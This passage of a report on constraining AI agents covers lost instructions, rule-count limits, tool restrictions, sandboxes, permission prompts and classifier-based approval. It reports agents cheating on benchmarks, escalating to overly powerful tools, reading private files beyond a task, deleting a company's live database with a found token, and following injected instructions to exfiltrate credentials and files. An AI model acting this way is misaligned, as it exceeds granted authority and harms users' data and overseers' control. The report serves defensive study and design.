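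Estimates of how many instructions survive summarization vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% on average, while *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that they kept 81% in 44 real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used small open-weight models and inserted a constraint into long, unrelated histories. In the real sessions, many instructions described the product the user wanted, and summaries lost 6.2% of those. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need a prohibition to continue.

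Some rules never reach the model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study of open-source projects with written policies on AI contributions. It reports that, without a reminder, agents opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs.

Agents can also become less likely to follow a rule as a session goes on, even while the rule is still in the context window. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions in which Claude Code was told to put a certain comment at the start of every function it wrote. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session. Much of the decline came in the first three or four functions, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis, so it needs confirmation. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes a similar decline in conversations, using a test called SEQUOR in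 which models had to keep to a user's constraints over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several.

### Too many rules, and rules that clash

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, such as a word limit, a compulsory first word, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed all of them:

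| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Some of this drop occurs because the chances of following each rule multiply, as they do over repeated runs. Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules 94% of the time, which implies about 99.4% for each rule. At that rate it would follow all forty rules 77% of the time, but it did so only 24% of the time, so the model also followed each rule less reliably as the list grew, or the rules interfered with each other. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may well follow longer lists reliably.

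The number of demands on a single output probably matters more than the length of the rule file, which would reconcile McMillan's results with Eliav's. McMillan found that lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect on whether Claude Code added the comment, and neither did moving the instruction within the file. The added lines were typical project notes, and few of them applied to the same piece of text as the comment, whereas Eliav's rules all applied to one short essay. McMillan's experiment also doesn't support Anthropic's advice to stay below 200 lines, though it tested only one trivial rule.

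Models follow accumulated rules more often when the rules are repeated. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, models received new formatting requirements over up to 20 turns, and repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points. The models could evidently meet many of the requirements they had been missing.

As a list of instructions grows, its items become more likely to conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) measured how hard pairs of instructions were to follow together and found more conflict in larger sets, which it says partly explains why compliance falls. The conflicts can be subtle. For example, limits on total words, total sentences and words per sentence may be easy to meet two at a time but hard to meet all at once.

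The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that when two rules openly contradict each other, Claude may follow either one. McMillan tested one such case by using a second file to prohibit comments inside functions, and the agent still added the required comment about as often as before. The rule requiring the comment was simple and came with a reason, an internal audit system, which may be why the agent kept following it. A shop that tells its agent both to resolve every complaint in one conversation and to wait for a manager's approval has a harder conflict, which will appear only when no manager is available.

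### Pressure to finish, and injected text

An agent can also break a rule that is clear, compatible with the others and still in its context, because following the rule would keep it from finishing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that an agent could succeed only by cheating. The leading models of the time often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

Salle and colleagues also saw agents cheat on tasks that were possible to complete. The agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, under rules against copying the original, going online or wrapping the original in new code. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs broke these rules. The cheating started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context window, so forgetting can't explain how it began. In AuthorizationBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It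 then searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps before finishing.

Injected text gets the most attention as a cause, but in AuthorizationBench it led agents to overstep less often than ordinary circumstances did. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the source of pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when the pressure came from malicious text and in 23.5% when it was innocent, such as a colleague without authority who made an extra step sound reasonable, or an approved procedure that took longer than a shortcut. This may be because companies train their models to distrust instructions in tool results, and a helpful colleague doesn't resemble an attack. Injection could still be at least as dangerous, because the benchmark's malicious texts were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep revising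 and will aim for the most damaging action available. The rate of overstepping also varied by model, from 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 24.9% for GLM 5.3.

### Why task success can hold up while rules fail

In the rule-file experiment *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, a coding agent fixed about as many bugs with 50 rules as with none. This is compatible with the collapse in Eliav's scores at 80 rules, because the experiment measured bug fixes, not obedience, while Eliav scored an essay zero if it broke a single rule. If an agent follows each of 50 rules 95% of the time, independently, it will obey all 50 in only 8% of runs and typically break two or three, but it may still fix every bug it would have fixed otherwise.

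Salle and colleagues found that, for two models with context windows of about a million tokens, compacting the context earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores. Yet in the same experiment, across the models tested on the rebuilding task, the first summary had lost about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. The agent could recover the goal and its progress by rereading its own files, but it could not recover the rules this way because they were not in the files. AuthorizationBench also found no correlation between a configuration's completion rate and how often it overstepped.

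Direct measurements of how often agents follow rule files are less encouraging than the task scores. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites one in which agents complied with AGENTS.md rules 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt. The evidence on task success is also mixed. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which rule files did not consistently help agents solve more tasks and raised token costs by more than 20%.

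### What better training would fix

There is good evidence that models are getting better at following rules. GPT 6 Astra passed 31.8% of DeputyBench's main tasks, while GPT 6.2 Astra passed 59.8%. The newer version also read fewer protected records too early and refused less legitimate work. Training aimed directly at the problem helps too. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, rewarding Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, only when it met every requirement raised its score by 6.7 percentage points. Improving general ability is a less reliable remedy, since the stronger models in ImpossibleBench tended to cheat more.

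A more obedient model would overlook fewer rules in a long list, keep following them later in a session, resist injected text more often and stop when it couldn't finish a task honestly. Training would reduce these failures but might not eliminate them, and each additional run gives an agent another chance to break a rule. When Zhang, Li and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in each configuration, 24.3% of agent-task combinations included at least one run that overstepped.

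A model that is better at following instructions still can't follow a rule that has dropped out of its context window. If Yue was right about the cause, such a model might only have followed the faulty summary more closely. Better summaries would help, and so would a harness that keeps the rules separate from them. Chen had the harness put the rule back after every compaction, which used about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to pick out users' constraints and attach them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints.

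The premature reads in DeputyBench are a mixed case. The models applied the rules correctly once a checklist named the conditions, so they lacked the foresight to look for a condition before opening a record. Training might teach that, but it is a different skill from following instructions. A person has to resolve vague or conflicting instructions. Even a perfectly obedient agent can't tell whether "sort out the complaint" includes a discount, and if two rules are incompatible, it has to break one of them. It can ask, as the more careful agents in AuthorizationBench did, but someone at the shop then has to answer.

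## Restricting which tools an agent can call

Unlike a natural-language rule, a tool restriction holds no matter how long the session has run or what a customer has written. The hard part is deciding which tools to remove, because most tools that could do harm are also useful.

### Least privilege

Restricting an agent's tools applies an old principle from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and if somebody misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to investigate. In their airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but can't print a passenger list, so a police request for the list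 has to go to management. Similarly, the shop's agent could be allowed to look up the customer who is writing, but not to list all customers.

Two more of their principles matter for agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means starting from no access and listing what is permitted, rather than listing what is forbidden. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because somebody soon complains about access that is wrongly blocked, while access that is wrongly allowed may go unnoticed. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object. A $100 limit in the refund tool achieves little if the agent can also write to the payments table through a database tool.

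### Whether agents hold back by themselves

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents leave powerful tools alone until they need them. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks. In each task the agent has six tools, any one of which can do the whole job. Three have modest powers, and three have more than the job needs, such as an administrator's override. The first call to each modest tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works. The powerful tools work the first time. An agent fails if, within five turns, it uses a powerful tool before trying all three modest ones.

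Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the tasks. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B failed 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2's failures mostly followed errors. It used a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one after trying one less powerful tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. In one task, Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment service returned a message that it was briefly unreachable and that the agent should retry, but the agent instead used an administrative tool that skipped the usual checks.

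The test is strict, because a human technician might also use the administrator's tool after two others had failed, and the standard instructions told the agents they could try other tools after a failure. But written instructions to the contrary didn't help much. Yang and colleagues told three small Qwen models to prefer the least powerful tool, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry at the same level before escalating. The failure rate fell, but the effect weakened once the less powerful tools started returning errors, which is the situation the last instruction covers. Nobody ran this comparison on the stronger models, which may follow such instructions better.

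Rewarding models for finishing with modest tools did more, bringing Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%. Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to transfer. Of two models trained to refuse harmful requests, one improved slightly on ToolPrivBench and the other got worse. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) also trained a small model to use no more authority than a task needs. It finished safely in 98.5% of runs on unseen tasks, up from 64.4%, but they conclude that such training does not replace permission checks and sandboxes.

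Restricting agents to lower-privilege tools would completely solve the problem ToolPrivBench tests for, and the agents could still do every task in the benchmark. In real tool sets, lower-privilege tools can rarely do everything an agent needs to do.

### Forms of restriction

The shop could restrict its agent bluntly, by withholding whole tools, or more finely, by limiting what each tool can reach.

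| Restriction | Example in the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a tool out | No refund tool, so staff issue all refunds | The agent promises a refund it can't make |
| Allow or deny list | The agent may use only order lookup, refunds and email | It uses any of the three on the wrong person |
| Read-only version | The agent can query orders but not change them | It reads records it has no reason to read |
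| Limit on arguments | Refunds only up to $100 | It refunds $80 to an impostor |
| Narrow credential | A database login that shows only the current customer's rows | It misuses that customer's own data |
| Subagent with fewer tools | A subagent reads attachments but can't send email or pay | It returns misleading text to the main agent |

Finer restrictions block less of the agent's legitimate work, but someone has to write and maintain them. The harness enforces limits on a tool's arguments, whereas the database enforces a narrow credential, so the credential still restricts the agent if the harness has a bug or the agent reaches the same data through another tool.

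### How Claude Code matches a call

According to Anthropic, Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. Deny rules block a call, ask rules require a person's approval, and allow rules let the call run without approval. When the model proposes a call, the harness checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. If an administrator denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule can't make an exception for the harmless command that lists files.

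Suppose the shop connects its systems through a server named "shop", using MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents). Leaving out the format of the settings file, its rules might be:

```
allow  mcp__shop__get_*
ask    mcp__shop__issue_refund
deny   mcp__shop__delete_customer
```

The first rule covers every tool whose name begins with "get_". Because the rule matches only names, it amounts to read-only access only if those tools do nothing but read. The last rule denies a whole tool, so the harness removes that tool from the model's input. A deny rule can also cover only some uses of a tool, in which case the tool stays in the input and the harness blocks matching calls when the model attempts them.

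The deny rule also shows why Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted lists of prohibitions. To catch typos, Claude Code normally warns at startup about a deny rule that matches no known tool. But it exempts names containing an underscore, and all the shop's tool names contain one. If the developer misspelled "delete_customer" in the rule, the tool would remain available and no warning would appear.

Text in CLAUDE.md doesn't affect whether the harness runs a call. If someone adds a line permitting the agent to delete customers, the deny rule still applies. It is more dangerous to forbid refunds in CLAUDE.md while an allow rule covers the refund tool, because any refund the model attempts will go through.

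Deny and ask rules can also check an argument, but only by matching its text, with a wildcard for any characters, so they can't express "more than 100". The shop could put that limit in the refund tool's own code or in a hook, which is code that the harness runs just before a tool call. Rules about shell commands are weaker because they match the command's text, and a differently written command can run the same program. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox when a restriction has to hold.

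### A policy language for tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a language that can express the $100 limit. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments, and a "fallback" says what happens to a blocked call. Two rules would cover the shop's refunds (the second needs a fallback too, omitted here):

```
forbid issue_refund when { 100 < amount },
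  fallback return "Refunds above $100 need a manager.
                   Pass this case to a colleague."
allow  issue_refund when { 0 < amount }
```

Before each call, the harness collects the rules for that tool and checks the ones that forbid calls first. A $400 refund meets the first condition, so the tool doesn't run and the model receives the message. A $60 refund fails the first condition but meets the second, so the tool runs. A refund of minus $20 meets neither, so Progent blocks it, as it does any call that no rule allows. That includes a call to delete a customer, even though the developer never thought to forbid it. Fallbacks can also stop the run or ask the user to decide.

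The rules check only the tool's name and arguments, so they can't verify that a parcel came late. Adding an argument such as "parcel_was_late" wouldn't help, because the model would fill it in. The refund tool has to look up the delivery date itself.

An agent with a wider range of jobs needs a different policy for each job, so Progent can have a language model write the policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes a wider policy. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrower policy that allows messages only to that name.

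If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether a change meets the condition. Any change that doesn't meet it needs approval. If a malicious email causes the policy-writing model to permit forwarding the inbox to a stranger, the change adds a permission, so it goes to the approver, who can refuse it. In the experiments, only 6% of updates needed approval.

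This design assumes that the user is honest, which suits a personal assistant better than a shop. The shop's user is a customer who may be lying about who they are, so their message shouldn't determine the policy. The two refund rules belong in the fixed policies that Progent also supports, which developers write by hand and a generated policy can't override.

### Working out which tools a task needs

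A team whose agent does one job with a dozen tools can write the tool restrictions by hand. For larger collections, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which recomputes at every step which tools the agent can see. Because the set of tools depends on earlier steps, this is strictly an enforced workflow by this report's definitions, although its purpose is least privilege.

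The method needs a description of each tool: the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its cost, its risk (low, medium or high), and any authorisation that must exist before the agent sees it. It also needs the facts known so far and the goal. It then proceeds as follows:

1. If the goal is met, show no tools.
2. Otherwise, find the cheapest chain of tools from the known facts to the goal.
3. Take the tools in that chain that could run now.
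4. Remove any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorisation is missing.
5. If nothing remains, show the least risky useful tool that could supply the missing authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm. If no trustworthy tool can supply it, show no risky tool and ask for help.

If the request is to summarise an email, the chain is search, read, then summarise, so the tool for sending email never appears. If the request is to reply, that tool appears only at the end, after the recipient is confirmed.

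A chain's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, where a medium-risk tool counts 1 and a high-risk tool counts 4. Lower scores are better, and the operator chooses λ. With λ = 0.5, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, lower than the 4 for a safe four-step chain. With λ = 2, the high-risk step scores 9, so the safe chain is preferred.

Iyer and Babu compared the method with simpler filters on 182 simulated office tasks and a library of 100 tools, 26 of them medium- or high-risk. The "agent" was a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction for which it could see the tool:

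| Tools shown | Risky tools visible per step | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| All that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Next in the shortest chain | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

Keyword matching removed about nine-tenths of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still available. The setting λ = 0.5 exposed the fewest risky tools but failed half of the tasks that legitimately needed one. On some tasks, the method planned to use a risky tool as a shortcut, then withheld it for lack of authorisation, so the task stalled.

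The zeros are less impressive than they look because they largely follow from the design. An agent can't call a tool that the harness won't offer, and seven real language models produced the same zero. The guarantee also depends on where the authorisation comes from, and Iyer and Babu show that the defence fails if injected text can forge an authorisation. In their benchmark, just reading an email can count as confirming the recipient, based on the email's verified details, though a bank would presumably require more.

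The method also depends on somebody describing every tool correctly. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests which tools a job needs. It runs the agent in a test environment, removes a tool, resets everything and checks whether the agent still succeeds. It measures a tool's necessity as the resulting drop in the success rate.

In one test, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool for reading files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%, and removing the tool for creating reports cut it to 8%. Removing the command-line tool made no clear difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of runs when it had all 47 tools. Without it, the agent read copies of the logs another way. A developer who kept every tool the agent regularly used would have left it with a dangerous tool it didn't need.

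PRISM trains a model on these trials to predict the effect of removing other combinations of tools. It then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a fixed set of tools before the session starts. Across 325 tasks from three benchmarks, the average role had 9.9 tools, compared with 45.7 under full access. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks with the smaller sets and 79.4% with all the tools, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The method needed 512 trial runs per benchmark and an environment that resets cleanly. A shop with a live payment system would have to build such an environment.

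### Effects on attacks, useful work and accuracy

*AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test of prompt injection, gives agents simulated email, banking, travel and chat accounts with 70 tools in total. One of the defences tested on it, the tool filter, uses a language model to identify the tools the user's request needs and removes the rest before the agent starts. *PromptArmor* (2025) found that this filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 54.5% to 0.8%, but also reduced the score for completing users' tasks from 64.3% to 18.8%.

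Shi and colleagues blame the filter's coarseness. It ignores arguments, so it can only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it. It also has to choose tools before the agent has read anything, when the request may reveal little about which ones the task needs, as with Alice's to-do list. In their own tests on AgentDojo, mostly with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without a comparable loss of useful work. That result held even when the approver accepted every proposed permission. With a policy that was never updated, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, and with a careful human approver, none did.

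More recent work shows that agents without such limits can still be very vulnerable to attack. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected four models, including GPT-5, to 122 real tools for cloud servers, databases, email and files, with no added defence. Carefully written injections succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. In PRISM's test on AgentDojo, agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of attacks when they had all their tools, and in 6.1% when they had PRISM's reduced sets. Most of the attacks that still got through were on tasks that required permission to change something.

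PRISM's figure for Progent in the same test is 20.5%, far above the 1.0% that Progent reports. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Luo and colleagues wrote their own Progent policies and counted any high-risk action, but the protection a policy language gives evidently depends on the policies people write in it. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Models have become more resistant to attacks since GPT-4o. In Progent's tests, only 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with no defence, and adding Progent still cut that to 0.5%.

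For now, safety is a much better reason than accuracy to restrict an agent's tools. There is little evidence that giving an agent fewer tools, and so fewer wrong choices, makes it more accurate. Luo and colleagues mention a few cases in which adding tools lowered the success rate, apparently because the agent had too many options, but on average their agents did no better with ten tools than with 46. The causal gating experiment couldn't have shown an improvement in accuracy, because its simple program finished every task even with all 100 tools visible. Showing all of them did use about 22 times as much text per task as causal gating, so a short list at least saves money.

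### Permitted tools that are harmful together

Kaptein and colleagues describe a leak in which an agent reads confidential records and then emails an outsider. This can happen even when the shop has limited both the database tool and the email tool. Suppose the shop makes the database tool read-only and lets the email tool send only plain text. If a customer's message contains hidden instructions to collect other people's addresses and send them to an outside account, the agent can obey them without making a forbidden call.

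The method from Iyer and Babu has this weakness too. They acknowledge that their risk labels apply to one tool at a time and miss tools that are dangerous only in sequence. Data leaks can happen this way, and they were the largest category of attack in the tests with 122 real tools, at 36%, because most of the connected services offered some way to send data out.

Finer restrictions can prevent data theft by limiting either what the agent can read or where it can send it. A database login that shows only the current customer's rows leaves little to steal. If the email tool takes no address and always writes to the one on file, the agent can't use it to send data to anyone else. Splitting the work between a subagent that reads and one that sends is less dependable, because the first has to pass something to the second, and even a summary can include a list of addresses.

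PRISM looks for dangerous chains of tools in advance. It maps the tools, linking one to another if the first's output could serve as the second's input, or did so in test runs. It then calculates what share of the high-risk tools an attacker could reach after taking over any one permitted tool, and picks a set of tools that keeps this share low even for the worst starting point. An attacker could reach all the high-risk tools when the agent had full access, and 15.9% of them with PRISM's sets. When Luo and colleagues left out this step, the figure rose to 27.3% and the agents completed about as many tasks, so the number of permitted tools is a poor measure of danger. The map misses some chains, especially when one tool's output is reworded before it reaches the next.

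Saltzer and Schroeder described the same gap in 1975. Ordinary access control determines who gets information, and they also wanted to control what the recipient does with it afterwards. Their example was a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but mustn't pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. One system of the time labelled every new file with the highest secrecy level of anything that had gone into it. An agent's harness could similarly block outgoing email once the agent has read confidential records, though that would be an enforced workflow.

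### Blocking legitimate work

When restrictions block too much, it is usually because a person or model misjudged what a task would need. Tu and Tu cite a study in which leading models worked out permissions before a task began. The models withheld some access that the task required and granted some that it didn't. Tool sets based on past work also go out of date. If the shop started selling gift cards, an agent with last year's tools couldn't refund one. PRISM assumes that future tasks will resemble the ones it tested, and Luo and colleagues expect success rates to fall if a new kind of task appears and nobody updates the roles.

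Letting the agent request more access helps if someone is available to answer. When PRISM can't determine which role fits a task, it gives the agent only the tools that the two most likely roles share and asks the user about the other tools. This happened in 6.8% of sessions. An office worker could tolerate that many interruptions, but the shop's requests would go to staff because customers shouldn't approve them.

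The wording of a refusal probably matters too. Agents in ToolPrivBench often switched to a more powerful tool after a temporary error, and an agent that mistakes a refusal for a technical fault might do the same. Progent's standard message gives the reason for the block and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. That helps when an order number is wrongly formatted, but less when the blocked call is a $400 refund. The shop's message should tell the agent to pass the case on.

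Even carefully written restrictions block some legitimate work. The shop's fixed $100 limit, for example, blocks a larger refund even when a manager has approved it. The shop can have a person issue every large refund by hand or replace the limit with a gate that checks for approval.

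## Sandboxes and permission prompts for general-purpose tools

The shop's customer-service agent has a few tools that each do one job, so a list of them gives a fair idea of what it can do. Suppose the shop's programmers also use a coding agent to maintain the website. Its main tool is a shell, which runs any command a person could type on the same computer. With this one tool, the agent can edit a web page, run the tests, delete the whole project or send the customer database to a stranger. A browser is nearly as broad. If the shop's admin pages are open in it, an agent can issue a refund by clicking a button, even if it has no refund tool.

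Allowing only some commands doesn't help much, because many ordinary commands start programs that can do almost anything. The command "python" runs whatever script the agent has just written. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file let the agent start a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

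### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox leaves the shell in place and limits what its commands can reach. The operating system applies the limits to every command and to any program that the command starts, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. The limits can cover:

- files, meaning which folders the agent's programs can read or change
- the network, meaning which outside computers they can contact
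- processes, meaning which other running programs they can see or interfere with
- credentials, meaning which passwords, keys and access tokens they can find and use

A sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without a network limit, an agent following injected instructions could read a programmer's private keys and send them away. Without a file limit, it could change files outside the sandbox and use them to regain network access. Claude Code's default sandbox lets commands read files outside the project and relies on the blocked network to keep the contents from leaving.

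A credential is safest outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for Anthropic's own proxy, a program that relays network traffic. The proxy checks each request, for example to see that the agent is updating the right branch of the project. It then attaches the real credential, which the agent never holds, and forwards the request to the service that stores the code.

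Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) shows why such limits matter even when a model resists injection well. In one benchmark, about 0.1% of single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, and 5% to 6% succeeded when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. But in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, whom the model should normally obey, so it had little reason to be suspicious. Blocking network access would still have stopped the theft.

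Sandboxes can fail too, and agents under test have at times got outside the environment their developers intended for them.

### A container, a local sandbox and a virtual machine

Anthropic isolates its three main products in different ways:

| Product | Where the agent's commands run | What a failure can damage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | That container, whose files last for one session | Time to start the container, and no access to the user's own files |
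| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's machine | The project folder | Little delay, but the user has to understand shell commands to judge exceptions |
| Claude Cowork, for general office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user has shared with it | Time to start a whole virtual machine, and security software can't see inside |

A container is an isolated space in which programs run with their own files. A virtual machine goes further and simulates a complete computer with its own operating system. Anthropic chose between them partly based on how well users could be expected to judge risk. Claude Code can ask the user for an exception to the sandbox because programmers can usually tell whether a shell command is dangerous. Cowork needs a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgment, since most office workers can't assess shell commands.

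The virtual machine caused problems beyond its start-up time. The whole agent originally ran inside it, so any failure at start-up left the user with nothing that could respond. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out the tools that users connect from their own computers, because some had to communicate with other local programs. Those tools now run outside the virtual machine's limits, and administrators decide which ones to permit.

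Companies also found that the virtual machine hid the agent from the software that monitors their computers for intruders. Anthropic now lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

### How OpenAI's Codex does it

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for permission. By default, Codex on a programmer's machine can change files only in the current project and temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. A few folders inside the project stay read-only, including those that hold its version history and Codex's settings. If the project has no version control, which would let the programmer undo changes, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

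A Codex session in OpenAI's cloud has two phases. During set-up, the environment can install software over the network and use any secrets the developer has supplied. Before the agent phase starts, the harness removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network.

When a user turns on network access for local commands in Codex, those commands get unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy that permits only listed domains. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) sets a central policy that allows expected domains, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Staff can't choose to run Codex without the sandbox.

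Strict sandbox defaults interrupt legitimate work. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, found that many commands need unexpected privileges even for basic building and testing, so a simple sandbox would break the agent's workflow. Programmers who get tired of the interruptions may switch the sandbox off.

### Allowing a domain allows everything on it

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so Anthropic put their address on its list of allowed domains. An outside researcher showed that this let an attacker steal files. A document in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

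Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list of allowed domains as granting every function the agent can reach at that domain. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Its fix was a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the credential issued to that session, so a key supplied by somebody else no longer works.

Allowing an agent to contact a site without limiting what it does there has the same weakness as a rule that matches a tool's name and ignores its arguments. If the shop lets its coding agent download software from a code-sharing site, the agent may also be able to publish the shop's code there. The shop could avoid this by downloading the software before the agent starts, or by using a proxy that permits only downloads. But a proxy the shop builds itself may fail. Anthropic reports that well-established isolation software held up in all three products,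 and that the failures were in parts it had built itself.

### A credential left within reach

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found a Railway access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it had decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's dashboard let people undo such a deletion for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used carried it out at once. The backups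 also appeared to be gone. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

Railway recovered the data, as the founder of PocketOS confirmed in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

In a post quoted by The Daily WTF, the founder wrote that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete data. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens but admitted that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both sides have reason to shift blame, but they agree that the token could do far more than its job required.

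Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented this, and so would limiting the token to managing web domains. Leaving a "delete database" tool off the agent's list would not have helped, because the agent didn't need one. A list of allowed domains might not have helped either, since a team that hosts its software with Railway may well have to allow Railway.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

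At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to prompt the user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, with users paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Users approved about 93% of the prompts.

Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so even an attentive user might approve 93% of prompts. But at that rate a user refuses only about one prompt in fourteen, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. In Anthropic's data, experienced users let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users do, and they interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. This works only while they can follow what the agent is doing, which gets harder as its commands become more complex or several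 agents run at once.

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because a command that can't reach beyond the sandbox no longer needs approval. The figure doesn't measure whether people judge the remaining prompts any better.

A prompt also can't protect against anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's files run code before the user agreed to trust the project. Anthropic has since changed the software to process those files only after the user answers.

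### Letting a model approve actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement for most permission prompts. Claude Code runs harmless actions, such as reading files, and makes edits inside the project without any check. It sends other actions, including most shell commands, to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. The model first makes a quick decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons about the action more carefully and can reverse the decision.

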